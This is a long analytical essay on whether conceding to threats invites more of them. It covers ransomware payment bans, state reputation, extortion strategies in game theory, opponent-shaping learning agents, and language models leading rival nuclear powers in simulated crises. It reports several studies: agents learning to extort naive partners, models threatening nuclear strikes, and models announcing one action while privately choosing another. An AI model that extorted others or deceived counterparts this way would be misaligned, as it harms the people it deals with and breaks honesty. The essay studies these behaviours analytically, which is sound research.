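Refusing to pay may cost the average company less than it fears. The Home Office cites a 2023 industry study in which victims who paid had average costs of $5.06 million, and those who refused $5.17 million. These figures exclude the ransom, so on average, victims who paid more than about $110,000 lost more than those who refused. But victims without usable backups are probably more likely to pay and more badly damaged. If so, paying saved them more than the comparison suggests. The averages also don't show how severe the worst cases are. After criminals attacked Synnovis, a pathology provider, in 2024, two London hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

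Several governments have restricted how public bodies can respond to ransomware. In July 2022, Florida became the second American state, after North Carolina, to ban state and local agencies from paying ransoms, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Ransomware*. Mondaq's *Florida follows North Carolina in prohibiting state agencies from paying ransoms* explains that North Carolina also forbids agencies to communicate with the attackers, whereas Florida seems to allow it, and that Florida's ban appears to exclude public school districts and universities. In The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban govt ransomware payments*, a North Carolina official argues that the law discourages criminals from seeking money from public bodies. Government Technology reports that people who study hacking expect such laws not to reduce attacks. One way to test this would be to compare attacks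 on schools in the two states before and after the bans.

Britain now plans to go further by banning ransom payments by the public sector and operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced the ban on 3 December 2026. The government intends to include it in the National Security Bill, so it is not yet law. Medium and large organisations would also have to report attacks. Martin (2026) notes in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the announcement did not mention an earlier plan to make other victims tell officials before paying, so that the government could block some payments.

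The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents to a public consultation on the plans supported the targeted ban, and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. The 233 respondents were self-selected and were giving their expectations, so these figures are little evidence of whether the ban will work. Some respondents worried that a scheme covering only part of the economy would shift attacks to the rest.

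The ban has a more basic problem if attackers don't choose their victims carefully. In RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), the researcher Jamie MacColl says ransomware is largely opportunistic, and doubts that most criminals would take a limited British ban into account. He thinks it would probably take a full ban to get their attention. If a fifth of an attacker's victims can't pay and 56% of the rest still do, the overall share who pay falls only to about 45%, far above one in a hundred.

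Criminals can easily recognise a school or a hospital, but Martin reports that the government, for security reasons, won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators covered by the ban. An attacker who doesn't know that a company is forbidden to pay has no reason to leave it alone, and the company will have lost the option of paying.

### States that back down

Diplomats have long worried that conceding in one dispute will invite another. Treisman's account of Britain's concessions to the United States suggested that this doesn't have to happen, and political scientists still disagree about how often it does.

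Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge an opponent mainly by its present power and interests, not by whether it kept its word in the past. He examined leaders' private discussions. When German leaders debated in 1938 and 1939 whether Britain and France would fight, they argued mostly about military strength. In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. American and British officials still took him seriously when he renewed the threat in 1961, and Press attributes this to growing Soviet power.

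Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that studying crises misses much of the effect of reputation. If a state is known for standing firm, its rivals may never start a crisis with it. They therefore used records of military disputes to see which states faced new challenges, and found that states that had backed down were more likely to be challenged again.

Both findings could be right. A reputation for giving way might encourage a rival to start a dispute, and the rival might focus more on troops and interests once the dispute became dangerous. But states that back down are often weak, and weakness alone could attract further challenges. Controlling for military power can only partly correct for this, because rivals know things about one another that the statistical measures leave out.

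Targets behave as though concessions are dangerous. Todd Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) uses a formal model to explain why strong states' threats against weak ones often fail. A target that fears further demands wants compensation for the reputation it would lose by conceding. The threatener can't tell how strong this fear is, so it tends to offer too little, and the problem gets worse as its military advantage grows. Sechser's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused Soviet demands for territory, even though the Soviet Union had offered other land in exchange, and fought a much stronger opponent.

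That autumn Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet demands for military bases. The Soviet Union annexed all three the following year. Their concessions probably mattered more because they let in Soviet troops than because of what they revealed about the three governments. This is consistent with Press's theory, because the concessions changed the balance of power. The theory also implies that a state should worry more about conceding a base or a border fortress than about conceding something of no military use, even if both would hurt its reputation equally.

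### How large the effect would have to be

If Brandt and colleagues' estimates for 2001–2013 are right and measure the whole effect of conceding, concessions raise kidnappings by 64% to 87%, and ending concessions would prevent 39% to 47% of kidnappings. By the earlier break-even rule, refusing is then the better policy only if the harm from conceding is more than about 53% to 61% of the harm from refusing. If captors kill only half of the hostages for whom nobody pays, that threshold is about 27% to 30% of the harm from losing a hostage.

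A ransom alone would rarely cost a government that much if it valued the hostage's life as highly as governments usually value lives. But captors may also use a concession to do further harm. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of assault rifles it would buy. A released prisoner may kill people, and a government that frees prisoners on demand weakens its courts. Someone who expects these harms to be severe can reasonably favour refusal even if it deters fewer than half of all kidnappings.

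The estimates may also understate the difference between always conceding and never conceding. They come from governments whose citizens' captors won concessions in between a tenth and a quarter of cases. A government that conceded every time might attract many more kidnappers, as Brazil's experience suggests. Refusing every time might achieve little, because families, companies and other governments would still concede.

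Britain's ransomware ban could provide better evidence, because it would start on a known date and cover some organisations but not others. But the government would need reliable counts of attacks from before that date. If compulsory reporting begins at the same time as the ban, recorded attacks could rise even if the real number falls.

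## How learning algorithms and language models respond to threats

Researchers can fix how one computer player responds to threats and let the other learn whatever earns it the most. This allows a cleaner comparison of policies than historical records do, because those records can't show how kidnappers would have treated the same government if it had followed a different policy.

### Extortion without a spoken threat

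Suppose Alice and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma many times, with Armstrong's payoffs of 3 points each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that Alice can follow a fixed rule that makes her average gain above 1 a chosen multiple of Bob's, however he plays. If their average scores are *a* and *b* and the multiple is χ, the rule enforces

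*a* − 1 = χ(*b* − 1).

Alice needs to remember only the previous round. One rule that enforces a multiple of 3 is:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that Alice cooperates in the next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13, or 85% |
| Alice cooperated and Bob defected | 1/2 |
| Alice defected and Bob cooperated | 7/26, or 27% |
| Both defected | 0 |

If Bob always cooperates, Alice cooperates in seven rounds out of 11, and she averages about 3.73 points to his 1.91. If he always defects, both average 1 point. Any change that raises his average raises hers by three times as much, so if he cares only about his own score, he should cooperate in every round. Remembering more of the game than Alice does not help him.

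Press and Dyson simulated a player who makes small changes that improve their own score. Against an extortioner using a multiple of 5, this player ended up cooperating fully in every run, scoring 1.59 points a round to the extortioner's 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. The extortioner also has a reason not to be too greedy, because as the multiple grows, the extortioner's best possible average approaches 4.33 while the other player's falls towards 1, where cooperating gains them nothing.

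Alice never announces a threat here, but her defections punish Bob for withholding cooperation. Whether this is extortion depends on which outcome is treated as the default, because Bob does better than if neither of them ever cooperated but worse than if both always did.

Bob can improve his position only if Alice might change her rule. If he thinks 3 points each is fair, he could use calibrated refusal, cooperating during just under 73% of long stretches of play and defecting during the rest. Alice would then average slightly less than 3, so she would gain nothing by extorting him instead of cooperating normally. Bob would average about 1.67, only 0.24 less than if he gave in completely. But if Alice has "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, and left her rule running, his resistance only lowers both their scores.

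Extortioners do badly against one another because they soon defect in every round and get 1 point each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that extortion strategies evolve into less coercive ones, and *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) found that evolving populations favour generous strategies. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortion does better when the two players come from separate populations. Ransomware fits this condition, since the gangs that send ransom demands to hospitals seldom receive any themselves.

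### How people respond to extortion

People don't give in as readily as Press and Dyson's simulated player. For *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski recruited 60 people from a first-year biology course in Germany. Each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing that it was one or how long the game would last. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, proportional to 5, 3, 1 and 0.

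Thirty people faced an extortionate program, which enforced a multiple of either 3 or 1.5. The other 30 faced a generous program, which never earned more than its partner in the long run. In all cases, people would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

| | Extortionate programs | Generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| People's cooperation, first ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| People's cooperation, last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
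| People's cooperation, all rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| People who cooperated in all of the last ten rounds | under 14% | over 63% |
| Program's average earnings per round | 19.2 to 20.8 cents | 23.5 to 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against but less than the generous programs did. The harsher one made 19.2 cents a round, but would have made about 37 if people had given in completely. The people playing against it made about 13 cents a round and could have made about 19. Each drop of ten percentage points in their cooperation cost them 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9.

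It looks as if participants were willing to earn less for the sake of fairness, and more than half of them said that equality had affected their decisions. They may also have needed more time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues doubt this, because the generous programs were equally complicated and people learned to cooperate with them. But *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) found that in a longer experiment, people eventually cooperated about as much with extortioners as with generous partners. Resistance may therefore weaken if the extortioner never gives way.

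Resistance to extortion weakens when the extortioner has more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group could replace a partner. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents a round, while their partners earned 16.1. When the player with this power did not extort, that player and their partners each earned 22.1 cents. The players chose whether to extort, so some of the difference may come from the groups they were in.

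D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people often try to extort one another. These attempts succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the other games, the attempts made cooperation collapse.

Rewards for winning can keep people extorting even when extortion earns less than generosity. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did, because their partners resisted. The extortioners did not become more cooperative in response, and a €10 bonus for winning more than made up for their lower earnings. The same could happen with AI agents trained in tournaments,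 where beating a partner can matter more than earning a high score.

### Learners that exploit other learners

A simple learning algorithm has no sense of fairness that would make it resist threats. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. A naive learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Two naive learners playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up always defecting.

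In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its actions partly to influence what its partner learns. LOLA, an early method from 2018, calculates how the agent's behaviour will affect the partner's next learning step. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to know the partner's learning method. Its agent treats each whole game as a single move in a longer contest, and learns by trial and error which moves lead the partner to cooperate later.

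The experiment used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player got −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 against each other. When a naive learner faced the shaping agent, the learner got −2.14 and the shaper got −0.51. The shaper first copied its partner's last move until the partner had learned to cooperate. It then alternated between extortion and outright defection, so the partner never settled on a good reply.

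The naive learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting, but it lost more than that because it kept adapting too late. Lu and colleagues also tested a partner that could see the shaper's next strategy and choose the best reply. Against this partner, the shaper learned something close to Press and Dyson's extortion rule and averaged −0.71.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) repeated the experiment with language models, training two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The naive copy updated after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after five games and received a running count of past outcomes. They also used Chicken, in which each player gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3.

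| Game | Each player's average, two naive learners | Shaper's average | Its naive partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The Chicken result comes closest to the problem of always giving in. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and its partner learned to swerve nearly every time. This avoided almost all crashes, but the partner got 1 point in nearly every round. The partner could have made the shaper's strategy unprofitable by going straight in slightly more than one round in seven. But as long as the shaper kept going straight, each refusal to swerve left the partner 6 points worse off, so its training pushed it towards giving in.

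The experiment was limited to small models that could reply with only a single word or letter, so they couldn't bargain or explain themselves. The shaper also had the advantage of tracking how its partner changed over several games, which it needed in order to exploit the partner. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave another naive learner a count of the outcomes within each game, but this alone did not reliably let it exploit its partner.

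### What happens when both sides can extort

Agents can be exploitable even when their internal parameters don't change. Language models can adapt within a single conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that adapt this way during a 100-round prisoner's dilemma.

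1. They trained an agent against many randomly chosen fixed strategies. It learned to work out which one it faced and find the best reply within the game.
2. They froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative.

Two of Press and Dyson's extortioners would defect forever, but the agents in the third step could still adapt. Each rewarded the other for cooperating, and each responded to the reward. In a separate experiment, agents trained partly against each other and partly against the fixed strategies also learned to cooperate. They went back to defecting when the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the agents in advance whom they were facing.

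When both agents apply pressure, both can also lose heavily. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, each player loses 100 points in a crash. LOLA quickly learns to go straight, which works well against a naive learner, with LOLA averaging 0.94 and the learner −0.97. But two LOLA agents keep crashing and average −85.96. An extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma has to cooperate fairly often to give its partner a reason to cooperate, whereas in Chicken it applies pressure by refusing to move, so two extortioners crash.

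The order of commitment matters here too. Lu and colleagues' shaper normally started with a random strategy, and LOLA began going straight after its first update. The shaper then mostly gave way, averaging −0.94 against LOLA's 0.87. When the shaper could choose its opening strategy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

### Training a model to resist

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. They used the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. In one of the dividing games, each player privately learns how much the items are worth to them, and the players exchange messages before making their claims.

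Ordinary reinforcement learning made several language models greedy in all three games, even though they had started out fairly cooperative. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated too much when it ran with little reasoning, and agents that had learned to be greedy could exploit it.

The researchers' remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes which actions the training reinforces. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average from that point. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, *A*. Advantage Alignment instead uses

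*A* + *wBS*,

where *B* is the partner's advantage from the same action, *S* is a total of the agent's own earlier advantages that gives recent ones more weight, and *w* sets the strength of the effect.

Suppose an action punishes a greedy partner, with *A* = −0.5, *B* = −2 and *w* = 0.5. Ordinary training would discourage the action because the agent loses 0.5. If the agent has recently been doing badly, with *S* = −2, the new total is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, so training encourages the punishment. If it has been doing well, with *S* = 2, the total is −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, so training strongly discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help partners who treat it well and to punish those who don't, even at a loss to itself.

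Piche and colleagues then held the trained agent's policy fixed and trained a naive learner against it. The learner failed to exploit the agent and moved towards cooperation. This is a fairly demanding test, because the learner could look for weaknesses in a fixed policy over many games. The result is good evidence that susceptibility to exploitation depends on training, and that a model can resist exploitation without becoming uncooperative.

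The method needs both agents' rewards during training but not afterwards. A developer can provide these in a simulation but has to guess what real opponents will want. The games also involve repeated small losses. An agent that learns to give up half a point to punish a greedy partner may not have learned how to act when refusing once could ruin its owner.

### Whether language models concede

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, placed more capable language models in crises with much higher stakes. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn:

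1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different. Both sides acted at the same time.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions of different sizes, and no model ever chose one, though the models sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

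However, the games gave the models little reason to concede. Each game ended with a winner and a loser, whereas Bob can save $9,000 by paying Alice. Some scenarios also included the risk that the country would lose its other allies if it backed down. A model that never surrenders territory in such a game might still pay a small ransom when acting for a business. Instructions can also change how readily a model concedes, as in the April 2026 surrogate goal experiment.

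Threats usually failed to make the opponent back off. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes, and after 18% of those that involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons or anything more severe. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions. An opponent can also de-escalate without meeting a demand.

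GPT-5.2 provides the best evidence that predictable restraint invites pressure. When it had no deadline, it usually announced restrained actions and then took them. Its opponents came to expect this and escalated, and it lost all four of its games against other models.

| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
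| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed sharply under a deadline. In one game against Gemini, it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, based on GPT-5.2's record of restraint. A record of conceding can therefore mislead a threatener about what the target will do when the stakes rise, which can end worse for both than an early refusal.

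Four lost games are a small sample, and Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other features may have mattered. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one slowly lost territory. Restraint led to much smaller losses when the opponent was also restrained.

### Whether language models make threats

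The same games contain much stronger evidence that models will make threats. In every game, at least one side used nuclear signalling. Claude threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of its games, GPT-5.2 in 36% and Gemini in 29%. In one game with a deadline, Gemini told its opponent to stop all operations immediately or face a full nuclear launch against its cities.

The models also managed their credibility. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at middle levels they were more severe 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only about half the time overall, and it described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. This resembles Ellsberg's technique of appearing irrational to make a threat more plausible, but it brought Gemini few wins.

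In a single game where Claude played itself, the two sides rated each other as highly credible but still used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended on the seventh. This result fits the symmetry objection that a player who believes a threat may still prefer to escalate rather than give way.

A model's willingness to make threats is a poor predictor of whether it will concede to them. Claude threatened often and never conceded. GPT-5.2 held back from escalating in some games, which made it less dangerous but also easier to coerce. Payne suggests that this restraint comes from training on human ratings, which may reward peaceful answers whatever the situation, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If he is right, a developer's rule against aggression could make a model easier to coerce unless another rule covers how it should respond to others' aggression.

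### The missing experiment

None of these experiments shows a threatener a language model's record of conceding to explicit demands and lets it choose whom to threaten and how much to demand. The learning experiments come closest, because one agent trains against another's fixed policy. But their agents apply pressure by defecting or refusing to swerve, and cannot switch from a difficult target to an easier one. Payne's models studied their opponents' records, but those contained no concessions.

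The argument against giving in depends largely on the threatener being free to choose whom to threaten and how much to demand. If Alice must play against Bob whatever his policy is, an experiment can measure how much she takes from him but not whether his refusals would have kept her away. It also can't show whether paying $1,000 today leads to a demand for $2,000 tomorrow. A test with one fixed demand could make Bob's agent look much safer than it is, because a real threatener might first find out the largest demand the agent would accept.

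## What a measure of conflict should count

An experiment that let threateners choose their targets would still need a way to score the results. The obvious score is the number of threats carried out. An agent that always concedes does perfectly on that score but ranks near the bottom on other reasonable ones.

### Four policies compared

Suppose 100 people like Alice could each threaten a different person in Bob's position. As before, each threatener demands $1,000, and carrying out the threat would do $10,000 of harm to the target and cost the threatener $500. Five threateners are undeterred. The other 95 know the targets' policy and make threats only if they expect to gain. All the targets follow the same policy, threateners press the button whenever a target refuses, and making a threat costs nothing.

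| Targets' policy | Threats made | Threats carried out | Share carried out | Targets' total loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always concede | 100 | 0 | 0% | $100,000 | $0 |
| Concede half the time | 100 | 50 | 50% | $550,000 | $525,000 |
| Calibrated refusal (concede 30% of the time) | 5 | 3.5 | 70% | $36,500 | $36,750 |
| Always refuse | 5 | 5 | 100% | $50,000 | $52,500 |

The joint loss is the combined loss of targets and threateners. Payments between them cancel out, so it includes only the $10,500 that each press of the button destroys.

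Always conceding looks best if we measure conflict by executed threats or joint loss, but if we count threats made, the two policies that deter the 95 tie for best. The targets lose least with calibrated refusal and nearly three times as much if they always concede.

The share of threats carried out is a particularly bad measure of conflict. It ranks refusal last because it leaves out the 95 threats that refusal prevents and counts only the five that nobody could have deterred. Conceding half the time scores better than both deterrent policies, even though it destroys at least ten times as much money as either.

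If 14 threateners were undeterred instead of five, always conceding would be the cheapest policy for the targets too.

### When payments stop cancelling out

Extortion adds nothing to the joint loss as long as every target gives in. Economists once treated theft in a similar way, since the thief gains what the victim loses. In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies and Theft*, Tullock (2008, first published in 1967) argued that this overlooks the resources people spend on stealing and on preventing it. Thieves spend time and money, owners spend money on locks and guards, and society loses whatever those resources could otherwise have produced.

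Threats attract the same kind of effort. If preparing a threat costs *k* dollars, always conceding wastes 100*k*, because all 100 threateners prepare one. Calibrated refusal wastes $36,750 + 5*k*, and always refusing wastes $52,500 + 5*k*. So always conceding has the lowest joint loss only if a threat costs less than about $390 to prepare. Above about $550, it also wastes more than always refusing.

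Even these figures slightly overstate the case for conceding. Preparation costs raise the deterrence threshold, so the targets can concede more often without attracting the 95. If they concede at a rate just below the new limit, calibrated refusal has the lower joint loss once a threat costs about $270 to prepare. At that cost, they can concede about half the time.

A threatener who is sure of receiving $1,000 will spend up to $1,000 to get it. If competition pushes threateners' spending close to that limit, it uses up nearly all of the $100,000 that the targets hand over, and the joint loss is almost as large as the targets' loss. The number of threateners may also grow beyond 100 while extortion is profitable.

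Targets also spend money before anyone threatens them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that much of the contest takes place in advance, because people who expect extortion look for ways to reduce their losses. This spending can make refusing more expensive than conceding. If each of the 100 targets had to pay more than $500 to make a policy of always refusing believable, for example by setting up a trust that cannot pay threateners, they would lose less by always conceding.

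Preparation costs also make Bob's payment a conflict under the Cooperative AI Foundation's definition, which covers any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for the other. If Alice spent $250 preparing the threat, she gains only $750 while Bob loses $1,000. Both would have been better off if he had given her $800 without any threat.

### A truce that raised extortion

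In El Salvador, violence fell while extortion by gangs rose. The two main gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, fought for territory in which they could extort businesses. In 2015 the country had the world's highest murder rate, at 103 per 100,000 people. In March 2016 the gangs' leaders agreed to respect each other's territory. The homicide rate fell by nearly half over the next three months and stayed at about that level through 2019.

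*Market Structure and Extortion*, by Brown, Montero and colleagues, uses records of 51,576 payments to gangs by a large distributor of consumer goods and medicines between March 2012 and March 2019. Before delivering in gang territory, the company's drivers stopped to meet a gang representative and phoned the company's security team, which confirmed and recorded the amount. The average payment was about $8. Payments came to about $16 a day for each truck that had to pay, roughly half the cost of the driver's labour. The company said it generally avoided violent confrontations, so a count of executed threats would have made its relations with the gangs look fairly peaceful.

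The pact should have made the most difference where the gangs had been fighting each other. The researchers therefore compared municipalities where both gangs had been committing homicides with those where one gang committed nearly all of them. Payments followed similar trends in the two groups before the pact. Afterwards, the amounts paid rose by 20% to 25% in the formerly contested municipalities relative to the others. The results were similar when the researchers used prisoners' gang membership to identify contested areas, and when they accounted for a police programme that began around the same time.

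This comparison over time is much more informative than a comparison between places. Payments tended to be larger in municipalities with more homicides, but that doesn't show that reducing violence also reduces extortion. Gangs fight hardest over the places where extortion pays best, so high homicide rates and large payments can occur together even if a truce makes extortion worse.

After the pact, the gangs raised their prices, but the number of payments did not change noticeably. Someone who counted only payments or killings would therefore have missed the increase in extortion. Arrests of gang members for making threats did rise, which fits the researchers' explanation that the pact freed gangs to put more effort into extortion.

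The gangs made the pact with each other, so the victims did not cause any of this by giving in, and the study doesn't show that concessions lead to larger demands. Homicides also fell mainly because gang members killed fewer of their rivals, not because gangs carried out fewer threats against businesses. But the study does show that a fall in violence is poor evidence of a fall in extortion.

The pact also shows that adding up only the losses of the threatener and the target can leave out harm to other people. The distributor raised its charges to shops near where the gangs collected money by nearly a dollar for each extra dollar it paid in extortion. Pharmacies' prices for medicines rose by about 8%, and hospital visits for chronic conditions that need regular medication rose by about 9%. Brown and colleagues estimate that the extra extortion cancelled much, and possibly all, of the benefit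 of fewer homicides. Counting the gangs' extra income as a gain to society would make the pact look better, but few people would want to count it.

### Threats that leave no trace

Researchers can rarely get records like the distributor's. On ProMarket, the same researchers explain that Salvadorans report very little extortion to the police because they fear retaliation or doubt that the state will respond. If threats become more effective, official records may show less crime, because more threats end in a payment that both sides may have reason to hide and fewer end in a burnt truck or a body.

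Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by recording threats as well as fighting. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers cases between 1816 and 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) describes a related dataset that lists each action separately. The dataset has different codes for actions such as a threat to blockade a country, a nuclear alert and an attack, and it groups them into threats, displays of force, uses of force and war. Researchers can therefore count threats separately from violence.

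Gibler and Miller warn against using deaths to judge how dangerous a dispute was. By their count, nobody died in the Cuban missile crisis, which could have become a global war, while some of the armed clashes in their data were over goats and mules that had crossed a border.

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, argues that these older dispute datasets may overlook some of the most successful threats, because a target that complies immediately leaves no military confrontation to record. The datasets may also miss threats that the target ignored. Sechser therefore compiled a list of 210 threats in which one state explicitly demanded a change from another, such as giving up territory, and threatened military force if it refused. The targets complied fully in 87 cases, or 41%.

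Only 124 of the 1,881 disputes in the older data for the same period matched a threat on Sechser's list, even though he matched them generously. Many of the others involved no demand, such as when an aircraft strayed across a border or guards exchanged fire. The older data also contain errors. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* proposes removing 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total, because they don't meet the project's criteria. A rise in recorded disputes is therefore weak evidence that states are extorting one another more often.

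### Problems with counting threats

If executed threats are a poor measure, a natural remedy is to count every threat made. In the table above, this count correctly separates the policies that deter the 95 from those that don't. Threats are harder to count when some of them aren't explicit.

States often threaten one another without words. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of a book based on the same 210 threats, describes how they can do this through troop movements or exercises. Sechser counts such moves only when they accompany an explicit demand, so that both sides know what the challenger wants. This rule is sensible for studying why threats succeed, but it leaves out a state that masses troops on a border and waits for its neighbour to offer something. Military displays seem to matter a great deal, since threats that came with one succeeded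 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the rest.

A target can also concede before anyone threatens it. The Salvadoran distributor sometimes agreed an amount with a gang in advance, often for up to two months, so many of its payments probably involved no new threat. Suppose the 100 people in Bob's position each send $1,000 a year to a potential threatener to avoid being threatened. No one makes or carries out a threat, but the group still loses $100,000 a year. An agent trained to minimise the number of threats against it could learn to make such payments.

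Whether a threat looks like deterrence or coercion can depend on which situation is treated as the default. In the 1950s the United States threatened China to protect Taiwan. Americans saw this as deterring an attack, but China saw it as an attempt to force the country to accept its own division. Sechser tries to avoid such arguments by listing a threat only if it demands a physical change in the material situation, which excludes threats that defend the situation as it stands.

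This makes the count consistent, but it favours whoever acts first. If Alice takes $1,000 from Bob's account and then threatens to press the button if he tries to get it back, her threat doesn't count because she is defending the current situation. For this reason, Sechser excludes a 1996 dispute in which Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a small island. He notes that his definition implies no judgement about who was in the right.

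Counting every threat, including those that defend the current situation, overstates conflict. Bob might tell 100 people that he will retaliate if they destroy his money. If this keeps all of them from threatening him, he has made 100 threats and prevented 100. Criminal laws also threaten everyone in a country with punishment, but having many of them doesn't make the country violent.

It is also hard to tell how much harm deterrent threats prevent. Sechser points out that if the recipient does nothing, researchers can't be sure whether the threat worked or the recipient never meant to act. They can more easily judge whether a demand for change worked, such as a demand for territory, because few targets would have given up the territory anyway.

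The count also depends on where one threat ends and the next begins. Sechser counts several demands as one case if a single threat of force backed them all. A long list of Japanese demands on China in 1936 counts once, while the disputes over German reparations after the First World War count several times, because Britain and France renewed their threats with each new demand. By this rule, Alice makes ten threats if she demands $900 from Bob on ten occasions, but one if she demands $9,000 at once.

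### How many threats equal one execution?

One compromise is to count both threats and the act of carrying them out, but give threats less weight. Scoring disputes by severity has precedents. UC Davis' *Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs)* provides scores on a scale developed by political scientist Zeev Maoz, which runs from zero for no dispute to 100 for a war between states.

Suppose an executed threat adds one point to the total and every threat made adds *w* points, whether or not the threatener carries it out. The policies then score as follows:

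| Targets' policy | Score | If *w* is 0.02 | If *w* is 0.045 | If *w* is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always concede | 100*w* | 2.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Calibrated refusal | 3.5 + 5*w* | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Always refuse | 5 + 5*w* | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 |

Always conceding has the lowest score if an execution is as bad as 28 or more threats, and the highest of these three if it is as bad as 19 or fewer. The recommendation depends on where in this range the right number lies, and most people would have no firm view about that.

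The weight on threats is easier to choose if it represents something measurable. For the joint loss, it is the cost of preparing a threat divided by the $10,500 that carrying out a threat destroys. A preparation cost of $390 gives a weight of about 0.037, the point at which calibrated refusal starts to do better than always conceding. For the targets' own losses, no fixed weight works, because their loss from a successful threat depends on the demand. An index that gives every threat the same weight would not have reflected the Salvadoran gangs' higher demands.

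It seems better to report three quantities separately: how much damage carried-out threats caused, how much targets handed over, and how much both sides spent on preparing and protecting themselves. Readers can then work out their own total, depending on whether they count a payment as a loss or a transfer.

### Why agents can pass a scripted test by giving in

AI developers can measure far more than historians can because they design the situations in which they test an agent. But the simplest tests leave out deterrence. In the surrogate goal experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues, for example, each scenario begins after someone has made a threat, and the model can only give in or refuse.

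That format suited their purpose because they were not trying to find the best response. They wrote that it was unclear whether never giving in was a reasonable strategy. The format would become a problem if someone used similar scenarios to score how well agents avoid harm.

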